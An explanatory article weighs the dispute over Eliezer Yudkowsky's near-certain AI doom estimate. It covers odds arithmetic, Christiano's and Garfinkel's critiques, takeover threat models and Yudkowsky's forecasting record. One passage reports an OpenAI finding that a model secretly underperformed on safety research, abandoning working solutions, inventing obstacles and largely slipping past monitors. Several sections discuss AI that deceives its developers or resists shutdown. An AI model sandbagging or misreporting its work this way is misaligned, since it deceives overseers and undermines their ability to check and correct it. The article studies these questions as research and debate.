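# Was Yudkowsky overconfident in "Death With Dignity"? The dispute over his near-zero estimate of human survival

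## What the post claimed and how literally it was meant

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. On 1 April 2022 he published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, an online forum he had founded. He expected someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, before anyone had solved alignment, the problem of getting such a system to pursue aims its makers would endorse. He expected everyone to die as a result. Several researchers who also think the danger is grave, including Paul Christiano and Ben Garfinkel, replied that he had not justified that much certainty, and the argument has continued since.

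Yudkowsky had expressed similar views before the essay, in September 2021, when he took questions from anonymous invitees in a chat room. MIRI published the transcript that November. One invitee asked how he would redeploy the researchers present if he could dictate their work. He answered that he didn't know, that the situation looked incredibly grim, and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said they could only hope for a "miracle", by which he meant a pleasant surprise that broke some part of his model of the world. Preparing for one, he said, probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", meaning the course of events he thought most likely. He mainly blamed technical difficulty. He expected the first group to reach AGI to have perhaps three months, or perhaps two years, before the next group got there, and he thought that was far too little time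 to align a system strong enough to stop the others.

In the blunter April post, Yudkowsky wrote that survival was "unattainable" and that doubling humanity's chance of it would only take that chance "from 0% to 0%". He recalled fighting hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%. He acknowledged that his model might be wrong about something fundamental in a way that made the problem easier, but he gave this little weight. He compared it to rocketry, where a misunderstanding usually causes an early explosion and seldom makes the rocket fly better than planned.

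### Odds, bits and the logistic success curve

"From 0% to 0%" is a joke about rounding with some mathematics behind it. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds of survival are *p*/(1 − *p*). Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, here in base 2, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Log odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + 2^(−*x*)). Yudkowsky calls the graph of this probability against *x* the logistic success curve. It is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%.

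| Chance of survival | Odds of survival | Log odds (bits) | Chance after gaining one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | −9.96 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1:99 | −6.63 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1:9 | −3.17 | 18.2% |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 99% | 99:1 | +6.63 | 99.5% |

One bit of log odds adds almost 17 percentage points in the middle of the curve and a tenth of a point in the top row. Yudkowsky placed humanity at the far left of the curve, where even an excellent project barely changes the percentage, so he proposed counting progress in log odds, as "dignity points".

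That proposal already rules out a literal zero. Twice nothing is nothing, and the logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity, so if the chance of survival were truly nil no project could ever add a bit. The scheme only works if the chance is tiny and positive. (Near zero, doubling the probability and doubling the odds come to nearly the same thing, which is why he could treat them as one.)

Odds also show how far apart two alarming percentages can be. Someone who gives doom a 10% chance holds odds of 1:9, and someone at 99% holds odds of 99:1, which are 99 × 9 = 891 times as high, or nearly ten bits apart. By Bayes' rule, moving from the first estimate to the second requires evidence 891 times as likely in a doomed world as in one that survives. Moving from 10% to 50% takes a factor of only nine, while moving from 99% to 99.99% takes a factor of 101, though the percentage hardly changes.

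Overconfidence means holding a probability closer to 0% or 100% than one's evidence warrants. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often such events happen, so that their 90% predictions come true about nine times in ten. Nobody can check calibration on human extinction directly, because it happens at most once and would leave no one to check the forecast. Survival wouldn't settle the matter either, since a person who gives extinction a 99% chance expects to be wrong one time in a hundred. Critics have therefore had to challenge Yudkowsky's arguments or his record on other questions.

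### The April date and the meaning of "0%"

The post's date gave readers a reason to disbelieve all of this, and Yudkowsky played on it. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!", or rather that it is a preview of what he might need to say if matters ever got that desperate. The questioner, first relieved and then confused, asks how to choose between the two mental worlds and is told to figure out what is true. Just before this exchange, Yudkowsky had written that people liable to panic should have "an easy line of retreat". The joke, then, let readers dismiss the post if they wanted to. At least one commenter reported taking a long time to decide whether these were his real views.

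Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained how literally to take the post in a comment that he first showed to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then the institute's head, who both endorsed it. Bensinger wrote that only the title and the evasive last answer were jokes. He said the rest honestly stated Yudkowsky's views at the time, not a despair he might come to later, with no more hyperbole than usual for him. But Bensinger asked readers not to take "0%" strictly literally, because Yudkowsky writes colloquially. Yudkowsky also uses the figure loosely elsewhere in the post, where he says that a scheme in an untested field that at first looks 40% likely to work has "a 0% chance of working in real life".

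Bensinger also corrected the impression that the post represented everyone's views at MIRI. He wrote that it was false that the whole research team put the chance of success below 5%, and pointed to a survey he had run a year earlier. The people with the most say over MIRI's research did, on the whole, think success very unlikely. The Financial Times had reported as early as 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, though he was more hopeful for a time afterwards.

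In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) reported sending two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations; 44 replied. The second question asked how likely it was that "the overall value of the future will be drastically less" than it might have been, because AI systems failed to do, or to optimise for, what "the people deploying them wanted/intended". Seventeen of the recipients worked at MIRI. The five respondents who gave MIRI as their affiliation answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, against a median of 30% for all respondents.

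Bensinger warned that five answers out of seventeen are too few to describe an institute. But he used them only to refute a claim about "everyone", and three researchers answering near 70% is enough for that. The answers are not estimates of extinction, because a yes would also cover a future in which people live on comfortably while AI systems with the wrong goals waste most of the future's potential. One respondent, who answered 98% to the first question and 96% to the second, did mention "instant death", and a forum commenter later guessed from the style that this was Yudkowsky. Bensinger replied that the answers were anonymous and that he did not know who had written that one.

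### Which number did Yudkowsky hold?

The post contains no exact figure. In an exchange reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025), Yudkowsky insisted that it "at no point tried to give an absolute number" and was about fighting for changes in log odds. He is right, but a chance that rounds to 0% both before and after doubling must be under a quarter of one percent, and readers understandably inferred an estimate of about that size. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) read him as expressing a "virtually 100% chance" that misaligned AI kills everyone on Earth.

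People have often credited Yudkowsky with a more precise figure, 99.99%, but it is less well sourced. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, used it in the discussion beneath Garfinkel's post. When another participant questioned the numbers, Shah said he had heard them second-hand and that Yudkowsky might have been giving a probability "excluding miracles". A second commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's full estimate was around 95%, and that figures like 99.99% assumed his own claims were never too pessimistic. Neither Shah nor the second commenter had a citation.

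The New York Times (2025) published a better-attested number in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, where its reporter recalled that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, had put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5%. Yudkowsky made the remark in conversation, and it appeared in print about three years after the post, but the account is first-hand, and Lawfare describes his pessimism as stable since 2022.

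It is unclear whether Yudkowsky put the probability of doom closer to 95% or 99.99%, and these estimates are further apart than they look. The odds of doom are 19:1 at 95% and 9,999:1 at 99.99%, which is 526 times as high. Moving from the first to the second takes about nine bits of evidence, almost as much as moving from 10% to 99%. A critic could therefore rebut 99.99% without rebutting 95%.

### What the critics believed

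Expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a leading figure in machine learning, who considers it effectively zero. Most of Yudkowsky's critics fell between the two, and they were not all estimating the same thing. Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language-model alignment team before founding the Alignment Research Center, was tired of being misquoted and published separate figures for separate outcomes in April 2023.

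| Who | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel, 2022 | Low to mid single digits | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century |
| Shah, 2022 | Under 50% | "Doom from AI", not defined further |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takeover |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI |

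Christiano used "powerful" to mean able to make human labour obsolete. His 20% for mass death is 11% from takeover plus 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars. His 46% is the sum of takeover (22%), those other deaths (9%) and 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves collectively mad. He told readers to treat every figure as having half a significant digit, and said that his answer could vary between 33% and 66% from day to day. Garfinkel likewise reported "a lot of volatility" in his views, and said that even his own low figure was extremely high for a risk of this kind.

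A person's estimate can change a lot depending on which event they are asked about. A respondent to Bensinger's survey who gave 50% on the second question added that a narrower reading would lower it to about 15%. Differences in the event also inflate the gap between Yudkowsky and his critics. If Garfinkel's estimate is taken as 4% and Yudkowsky's as 99.99%, their odds of doom differ by a factor of about 240,000, or eighteen bits. If the 99.99% excludes miracles and Yudkowsky's full estimate is 95%, the factor falls to 456. Garfinkel's figure also covers only this century, including the possibility that nobody builds AGI before 2100. If, for illustration, he thought AGI by then was as likely as not, and that no such catastrophe would happen without it, his chance of catastrophe given AGI would be 8%, and the factor would be about 220. Together, these adjustments reduce the gap from eighteen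 bits to nearly eight, or to about eleven if Yudkowsky's figure is the 99.5% he gave the reporter.

With Christiano the correction goes the other way. His 46% makes him sound halfway to Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky was predicting death. Christiano had to explain that a widely shared figure of 50%, presented as his probability of AI killing everyone, described a ruined future. His closest figure to Yudkowsky's is 20%, and even that is broader than Yudkowsky's prediction, since it requires only that most people die and allows causes other than takeover. Compared with that 20%, Yudkowsky's odds are 76 times higher if his probability is 95% and 796 times higher if it is 99.5%.

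The gap between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's estimates remains even if Yudkowsky was assuming that nobody would do anything useful. Christiano's estimates take account of the efforts people will make. When asked to imagine no effort to avoid takeover, he raised his probability that human-built AI systems would take over from 15% to about 50%. He went as high as 80–90% only if that neglect continued indefinitely.

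## Whether the arguments justify near-certainty

In the April post, Yudkowsky mostly assumed that alignment would fail. He gave his argument in June 2022 in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which lists 43 reasons for expecting powerful AI to kill everyone. He set a low bar for success, saying he would accept any method that gave a powerful and useful AI less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought the problem could be solved in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work, he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

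Without the textbook, Yudkowsky argued, people would have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time an AI was able to kill everyone. Developers could only train it beforehand in situations where it couldn't kill everyone. He expected its abilities to carry over to the new situation better than its good behaviour, much as humans, whom evolution had shaped to reproduce, invented contraception. He thought holding back would only delay the danger, because weaker groups would be able to build the same thing a few years later. The leading group would therefore need its AI to perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and he thought no AI weak enough to be safe could do that.

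### Christiano's concessions and his charge

Paul Christiano responded on 19 June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also expected the world to become unrecognisable within years, perhaps months, of AI's first large effects, and thought no current plan for alignment was likely to work without a great deal of revision. But in the comments he put the risk of losing control this way closer to 20% than 99.99%.

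Christiano complained that Yudkowsky "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". Christiano admitted that he was stating most of his own disagreements without argument, so his list does not prove that alignment is manageable. But if several of his points are merely plausible, the chance of survival is well above a fraction of one percent.

When a reader in the comments mentioned having privately written a similar list of disagreements, Yudkowsky asked why it had been private and urged people to speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions. His reply did not address Christiano's points, but AGI Ruin had anticipated several of them. Another commenter, who had debated Yudkowsky, doubted that Yudkowsky understood his own central ideas well enough to justify his confidence, given how hard he found them to explain. Someone else objected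 that experts can have sound intuitions they can't put into words, and that their confidence should depend on whether they are right. That is fair, but the confidence then rests on intuition rather than on stated arguments, and outsiders who can't inspect an intuition have to judge it by the record of the person who holds it.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, posted in December 2023, disagreed with Christiano on many points and complained that he often answered Yudkowsky without first restating Yudkowsky's position, but acknowledged significant uncertainty on many of the questions. A later commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* thought that most people working on alignment were closer to Christiano on the points where the two men differed.

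### Learning before the first critical try

Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The first crewed Moon landing also had to work on the first try, but NASA had already flown and tested much of the equipment. Christiano expected researchers to learn from toy models of misaligned systems and from trying to understand what goes on inside real ones. He added that nothing would force developers to use those lessons, which made the institutional problem "vastly harder".

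In AGI Ruin, Yudkowsky wrote that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he doubted that it would still apply when it mattered. An AI that can see a real opportunity to defeat its makers faces a choice that no weaker system has faced. He also worried about AI systems that behave well to fool their developers. If such deception appears neither unusually early nor unusually late among alignment problems, about half of the problems will first appear after it. Researchers could try to provoke the later ones early, but they would have to foresee them all, and their fixes would have to keep working in a far more capable system.

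Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, go on to study the remaining problems. He also didn't expect a great leap, because developers train models continuously as the models gradually become more intelligent.

The two men still disagree about how well the lessons transfer. The first-try premise can't settle that, because one try would be plenty if the lessons transferred perfectly, while success would be luck if none did. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to expect some lessons to fail but no way to estimate how many, and doom is near-certain only if almost none of the important ones transfer.

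### MIRI's failure as evidence

Some of Yudkowsky's pessimism comes from his own work at MIRI, which had looked for a mathematical description of a "corrigible" agent, one that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about, and had not found one. Christiano thought this was only weak evidence that the goal was unworkable, because society had spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

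By Bayes' rule, a group's failure to solve a problem can be weak evidence that the problem is impossible. Suppose a group like MIRI would fail 95% of the time if corrigibility were merely hard, and every time if it were impossible. Its failure is then 1.05 times as likely if corrigibility is impossible, which is 0.07 bits of evidence. Moving from a 10% chance of doom to 99% takes nearly ten bits.

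Yudkowsky also had a theoretical argument, which deserves more weight than the failed search. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. He compared training an AI to accept correction with teaching a system arithmetic but insisting that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold in training but fail on unfamiliar problems. The analogy fits best if advanced AI systems pursue their goals as consistently as a calculator adds. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's reasoning about such goal-seeking was too loose to support firm conclusions.

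### Using AI to help align AI

Christiano expected AI systems to become useful for alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous. They would generate ideas, notice problems and suggest changes, at first in small ways. He thought that by the time they could double the pace of AI research as a whole, they could also greatly speed up alignment work. This undercut the scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself to a lethal level while alignment research makes no progress, though he did not think it solved the problem. He had also claimed that AI systems would make human alignment researchers obsolete while still weaker than people in many ways, but he withdrew this stronger claim after a commenter questioned it.

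Yudkowsky had rejected a similar hope in November 2021, in an exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He wrote that systems that do better alignment research than people are dangerous "in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", regardless of how they do it. AGI Ruin adds that people could not safely check the plans of an AI that understood the world better than they did. Christiano answered that in almost every field of research, checking a result is much easier than producing it.

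A current finding complicates Christiano's view. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research.

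The tasks were matched, so the gap can't be due to safety research being harder. A model with this bias would help with alignment less than with capabilities. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which suggests that checking is not always easy. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

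Still, the model completed about five-eighths as many items under the safety framing, so it continued to provide some help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts and thought that open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Its researchers discovered this in a system that had not killed anyone, which is the sort of learning from early failures that Christiano expected. The finding is a good reason to lower estimates of how much AI will help with alignment, but not to near zero.

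### Do mistakes usually make things worse?

Another defence of Yudkowsky's confidence comes from the April post, which compares alignment with rocketry, where mistakes seldom help. He expected alignment to be at least as unforgiving, and thought that even a scheme that seemed to him certain to work in theory might have only a 50% chance of working in practice.

Yudkowsky's rocket analogy is sensible as advice about a particular plan. A plan for a complicated machine depends on many assumptions, and a random error in them is more likely to break the machine than improve it. But his critics also asked whether the problem might be easier than he thought, and the failure rate of individual rocket designs doesn't settle that.

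Suppose someone is 90% sure that Yudkowsky's model is right and thinks humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival if it is. They give the other 10% to the possibility that alignment is much easier, and in that case they put survival at 50%. Their overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Bad surprises hardly affect the total, because they can only reduce a chance of 0.1% to zero.

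To reach the 99.5% chance of doom that Yudkowsky gave a reporter, this person would have to lower the probability of the easier case from 10% to about 0.8%, and the rocket argument gives no reason to do so. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that ignorance does not make success likely. Someone who knows nothing about rockets, for example, should not give their first design a 50% chance of reaching orbit. But that reply assumes alignment resembles rocketry in having a small target and no second attempt, which are the points in dispute. Christiano thought people mostly did not know how hard the problem was.

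### Multiplying stages and adding routes

Christiano also argued that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several may be enough. Most of the possibilities he listed were not part of his own central plan. Another possibility was ordinary policy influence. He thought that winning restrictions such as limits on powerful computers would take unusual success by historical standards, but that the chance was still much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate for human survival. If he was right, and if such restrictions would be enough to save people, Yudkowsky's estimate was too low before counting any other route.

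Nate Soares of MIRI argued in July 2022 that survival required many things to go right, and that a single failure could be enough to cause ruin. He was responding to people who had told him that he seemed to think catastrophe required an unlikely series of events. To avoid ruin, he argued, a leading organisation would need a workable strategy and enough time to carry it out. Its researchers would have to solve alignment largely without a real AGI to study, its managers would have to tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody could leak the technology to less careful groups. He allowed that strength in one area might make up for weakness in another.

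MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar argument for one step, the claim that AI could quickly outperform people in science and engineering. AI might have several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them would be enough. That makes this step more likely, but the conclusion still depends on other steps, including the claim that such an AI would want to do something that killed people.

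Both ways of counting are valid but can give very different answers. In the example below, survival either requires four conditions, each with a 50% chance, or has three possible routes, each with a 20% chance.

| Assumption | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Four conditions all needed, independent | 6.3% |
| Four conditions all needed, always succeeding or failing together | 50% |
| Any of three routes is enough, independent | 48.8% |
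| Any of three routes is enough, always succeeding or failing together | 20% |

The first row is 0.5 multiplied by itself four times. The third is one minus the chance that every route fails, or 1 − 0.8³. Correlation raises the chance of meeting every requirement on a list but lowers the benefit of having several routes. If Christiano's hopes all depend on the same thing, such as competent governments or reliable AI assistants, they raise the chance of survival less than independent hopes would.

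Soares acknowledged the same problem on his side. His conditions were correlated because a more competent world would do better at all of them, so he did not simply multiply their probabilities. He wrote that no number of additional obstacles could push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's future competence. A longer list of lethalities therefore can't justify near-certainty unless that one judgement is also nearly certain. A forum commenter later pointed out that many of his ruin scenarios also assume that alignment is hard, so many of them become much less likely at once if it isn't.

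Soares put the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. That is consistent with Yudkowsky's 99.5%, but the odds at 99.5% are 22 times the odds at 90%, and the disjunctive argument does not by itself justify the higher figure.

The dispute over stages resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They treated the outcome as an "easy call", which people can make without knowing the events leading to it. Their claim applies only if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, so a reader could accept it and still think humanity would probably survive by stopping in time.

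A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The blogger multiplied five probabilities: a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training then fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that people then don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can kill or disempower everyone.

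MIRI's researchers have long criticized such estimates for what they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Whoever makes the estimate has to set each figure on the assumption that all the earlier stages have gone badly. If ordinary training and better methods have both failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger first thought, and people have probably handled it worse. Someone who doesn't adjust for that will set the later figures too low, and multiplying them will give a tiny result. Doubling the three middle figures, to 60%, 60% and 80%, raises the answer eightfold to 21%, close to Christiano's 22% for an AI takeover. The correction can therefore raise the estimate a lot and still leave it far below 99%.

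Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) said the book's title had led them to expect evidence, but that it relied on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables and analogies. They have an obvious interest in whether the book is right, since they wrote that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. But Christiano, who took the danger far more seriously, had made much the same criticism of "AGI Ruin" in 2022.

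### What four years of AI progress changed

In spring 2026, a LessWrong writer who was not an alignment researcher compared AGI Ruin with Christiano's reply and with the AI models then available. The writer still agreed with most of the list but concluded that Christiano's predictions had held up better than Yudkowsky's. The verdicts below concern the models of about April 2026.

| Claim in AGI Ruin | Verdict in the 2026 reassessment |
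|---|---|
| Training an AI on a goal does not reliably make it pursue that goal | Correct |
| Many problems will not appear naturally in weaker systems | Correct, and Christiano had misread the point |
| People cannot hold off AGI for long | Probably wrong, since governments could stop its development for more than two years |
| Useful skills readily bring dangerous ones with them | Wrong in the way that matters, since companies have to train many skills separately |
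| AI capabilities are likely to jump suddenly | Had not happened yet |
| Capable AI systems will tend to resist correction | Doubtful, since working AI agents accepted changed instructions |
| People cannot check an AI's most useful plans | Wrong for the models the writer used in security research |

Commenters disputed several of these verdicts. One argued that the verdict on skills missed the point, because the models had become very good at software and AI research, where safety researchers would have preferred them to be bad, and remained weak at the conceptual work that alignment needs. Another replied that automated safety research had already produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research, including new methods of attacking language models. A critic of that reply said these results were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

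The writer mainly objected that Yudkowsky's argument relied on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution" without specifying where the danger began. Yudkowsky has usually replied that he was talking about more powerful systems, and that someone can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. One commenter added that danger need not grow steadily as models become more capable, and could stay close to zero for several generations before rising steeply once a model could hide its intentions and escape control.

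If danger does rise like that, the good behaviour of the models in the table is only weak evidence of safety. But the absence of a catastrophe by 2026 doesn't support a theory that predicts nothing unusual before the threshold. On this defence, the evidence from 2022 to 2026 barely changes the estimate, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty depends on the original arguments as much as it did in 2022.

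## Whether his forecasting record justifies such confidence

Some of Yudkowsky's confidence rests on judgement that he can't fully put into words, so anyone thinking of relying on it has reason to ask how his earlier judgements turned out. Ben Garfinkel examined them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), which he wrote mostly after "Death With Dignity" appeared. He considered Yudkowsky's record "at best fairly mixed" and thought it showed a tendency to state dramatic views too confidently. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments but giving his estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject.

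### Garfinkel's cases

In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and expected human extinction unless superintelligence came first. Garfinkel understood this to be a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to build AGI itself. Garfinkel thought the case was informative because, as in the 2022 forecast, Yudkowsky was far more confident than other people that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone by default.

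By 2001 Yudkowsky apparently believed that his own small team could build an AI that surpassed human abilities. He expected this by 2020 at the latest, and most likely in about 2008 or 2010. To help build it, the institute sponsored a new programming language called Flare, whose documentation promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically handle. In about 2005 he was still writing that a newer theory of his might let a few brilliant people build such an AI.

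Garfinkel's third case is the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about "FOOM", the idea that one AI project could improve itself fast enough to outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI that a small team would write after finding some deep insights. It would be able to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion would follow. When Hanson pressed him on how large the growth could be, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once the AI had developed nanotechnology.

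Garfinkel found four main reasons for this in the debate: human genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, the brain doesn't look very complicated next to a computer operating system, a small difference in architecture separates people from chimpanzees, and natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind. He thought these were far too weak to support such an extreme prediction. They suggest that a general intelligence could have a compact design, but they give little reason to think that a handful of programmers would find it or that it would run on cheap hardware.

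Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said Yudkowsky's record would surely look better in a fuller survey. He saw about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky was only about twenty in 1999 and had since disowned his work from before 2003. That disavowal covers the nanotechnology forecast and the 2001 one, but not the FOOM debate. Garfinkel also thought it did not address his concern, since Yudkowsky had mainly explained why he was slow to see the danger of misaligned AI rather than why he had been so sure of his technological forecasts.

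After a long discussion, Garfinkel also conceded that he had not properly defended his main claim, about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, and that he should have explained how he chose his examples. He had used the ones that came to mind from old papers and mailing lists he had read a few years earlier. He might also have dropped a further example, about an argument from decision theory, after commenters pointed out a more charitable reading.

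Garfinkel stood by the nanotechnology case. When one commenter compared citing it to digging up someone's bad high school essay, he replied that few young people found an organisation and spend years of their working lives on the strength of such an essay. Bensinger gave Yudkowsky credit for this, because he thought it better to act on an unusual belief than to hold it and do nothing. Acting on the belief does show that Yudkowsky was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether his forecasts were accurate.

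Richard Ngo defended Yudkowsky by arguing that original thinkers make more visible mistakes. That is a good reason to keep reading someone whose early ideas were often wrong, but not to adopt that person's probabilities. Someone who produces many bold ideas, and knows that most such ideas fail, should be less sure of each one.

### Whether he has a record at all

A month before Garfinkel's post, Jotto999 (2022) argued in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had no meaningful forecasting record. Jotto999, an active user of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts, compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble without saying when it will come, then takes credit whenever the market falls. To earn a forecaster's prestige, Jotto999 wrote, people must register their predictions in advance, make them clear enough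 that everyone can agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

Yudkowsky had provoked this by mocking Metaculus. In April 2022, after its users' forecast for a weak form of AGI moved about five years closer, he wrote of watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" and wondered what the forecast would look like in three more years. In May the forecast moved about another five years closer, after DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could play games and handle text. Yudkowsky said he hadn't changed his own view.

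Yudkowsky replied to Jotto999 that he had implicitly predicted in April that Metaculus would shorten its timeline again within three years, and that it had done so within a month. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one".

Eli Tyre answered that such remarks are too hard to judge, because if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten the remark. Another commenter, artifex, pointed out that the forecast was so volatile that most Metaculus users would have made the same prediction, and gave an 80% chance that it would shorten by another five years within three years. The forecast date did keep moving, from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September and later back to 2038.

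The May shift may not have been as foolish as Yudkowsky made it sound, either. One Metaculus forecaster explained that the main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system. Gato combined them, so this forecaster moved their estimate from 2034 to 2026.

Jotto999 also quoted Yudkowsky's reasons for not naming dates. Yudkowsky feared that any probabilities he stated would be "stupider than my intuitions", and that AGI timelines were bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 replied that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky was clearly willing to frighten people in other ways. Yudkowsky's first worry also applies to his other numbers. If his stated probabilities are less reliable than his intuitions, nobody should put much weight on the difference between 95% and the 99.5% he gave a reporter.

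Commenters collected the little evidence they could find of his record. A public registry showed that Yudkowsky had lost two bets and won none, though in one of them he had staked 1 against his opponent's 20. He had also bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the stock market reached its low for the year.

Bensinger later accused Jotto999 of a double standard. Jotto999 had objected when Yudkowsky counted loosely worded successes as a track record, but promoted Garfinkel's post, which counted equally loose failures. Bensinger thought the successes and failures should both count, just as Linus Pauling's record includes both his achievements in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C.

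The complaint is fair, but it doesn't justify Yudkowsky's near-certainty. His record includes some serious misses as well as successes if informal predictions count, and he has almost no record if they don't. Adopting his estimate out of trust in his judgement would require his record to be much better than other people's, and it isn't by either standard.

### Who won the FOOM debate

Yudkowsky claimed that events since the 2008 debate had borne out his side more than Hanson's. Christiano, commenting on Jotto999's post, mostly agreed. He thought Yudkowsky had been unusually good, and Hanson unusually bad, at judging how optimistic to be about AI progress. He also preferred Yudkowsky's view that AI would come from general methods to Hanson's view that it would come from engineering for particular fields. He called Hanson's forecasting method, which gave a timeline of about 300 years, crazy.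 Another commenter recalled Hanson's prediction that AI systems would learn to use CYC, a database of hand-entered facts, well before they could learn from ordinary human writing, but large language models learned from ordinary writing first.

But Christiano thought Yudkowsky had done badly on the question that gave the debate its name. By 2022 AI projects were costing billions of dollars, and it looked even less likely than in 2008 that nine people in a basement could take over the world. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released its language model GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Christiano replied that neither model was anywhere near taking over the world and that projects were growing. Ten months later a commenter counted 290 names in the credits for GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view,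 though he still expected small groups to stay close to the frontier.

Christiano also wrote in 2022 that scale and engineering were driving AI performance more than clever ideas were. Habryka agreed that this was true of the previous few years but expected it to change.

Hanson had not foreseen modern machine learning either, but he had put more weight than Yudkowsky on computing power and data. Garfinkel thought this emphasis better fitted the progress since 2008. Yudkowsky was right to bet on general methods, but he seems to have been wrong about who would build AI and on what equipment.

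### The Olympiad bet

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 credited Yudkowsky for being willing to bet. Yudkowsky and Christiano had spent part of November 2021 looking for a disagreement that would be settled before AI transformed the world. They found only one clear one, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six hard problems over two days.

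Christiano (2022) set out the terms of the bet that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The two bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and when he didn't revise this, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%. They staked credibility, which Christiano measured in bits, and the winner's gain depends on how much more probability he gave to the actual outcome than the other did.

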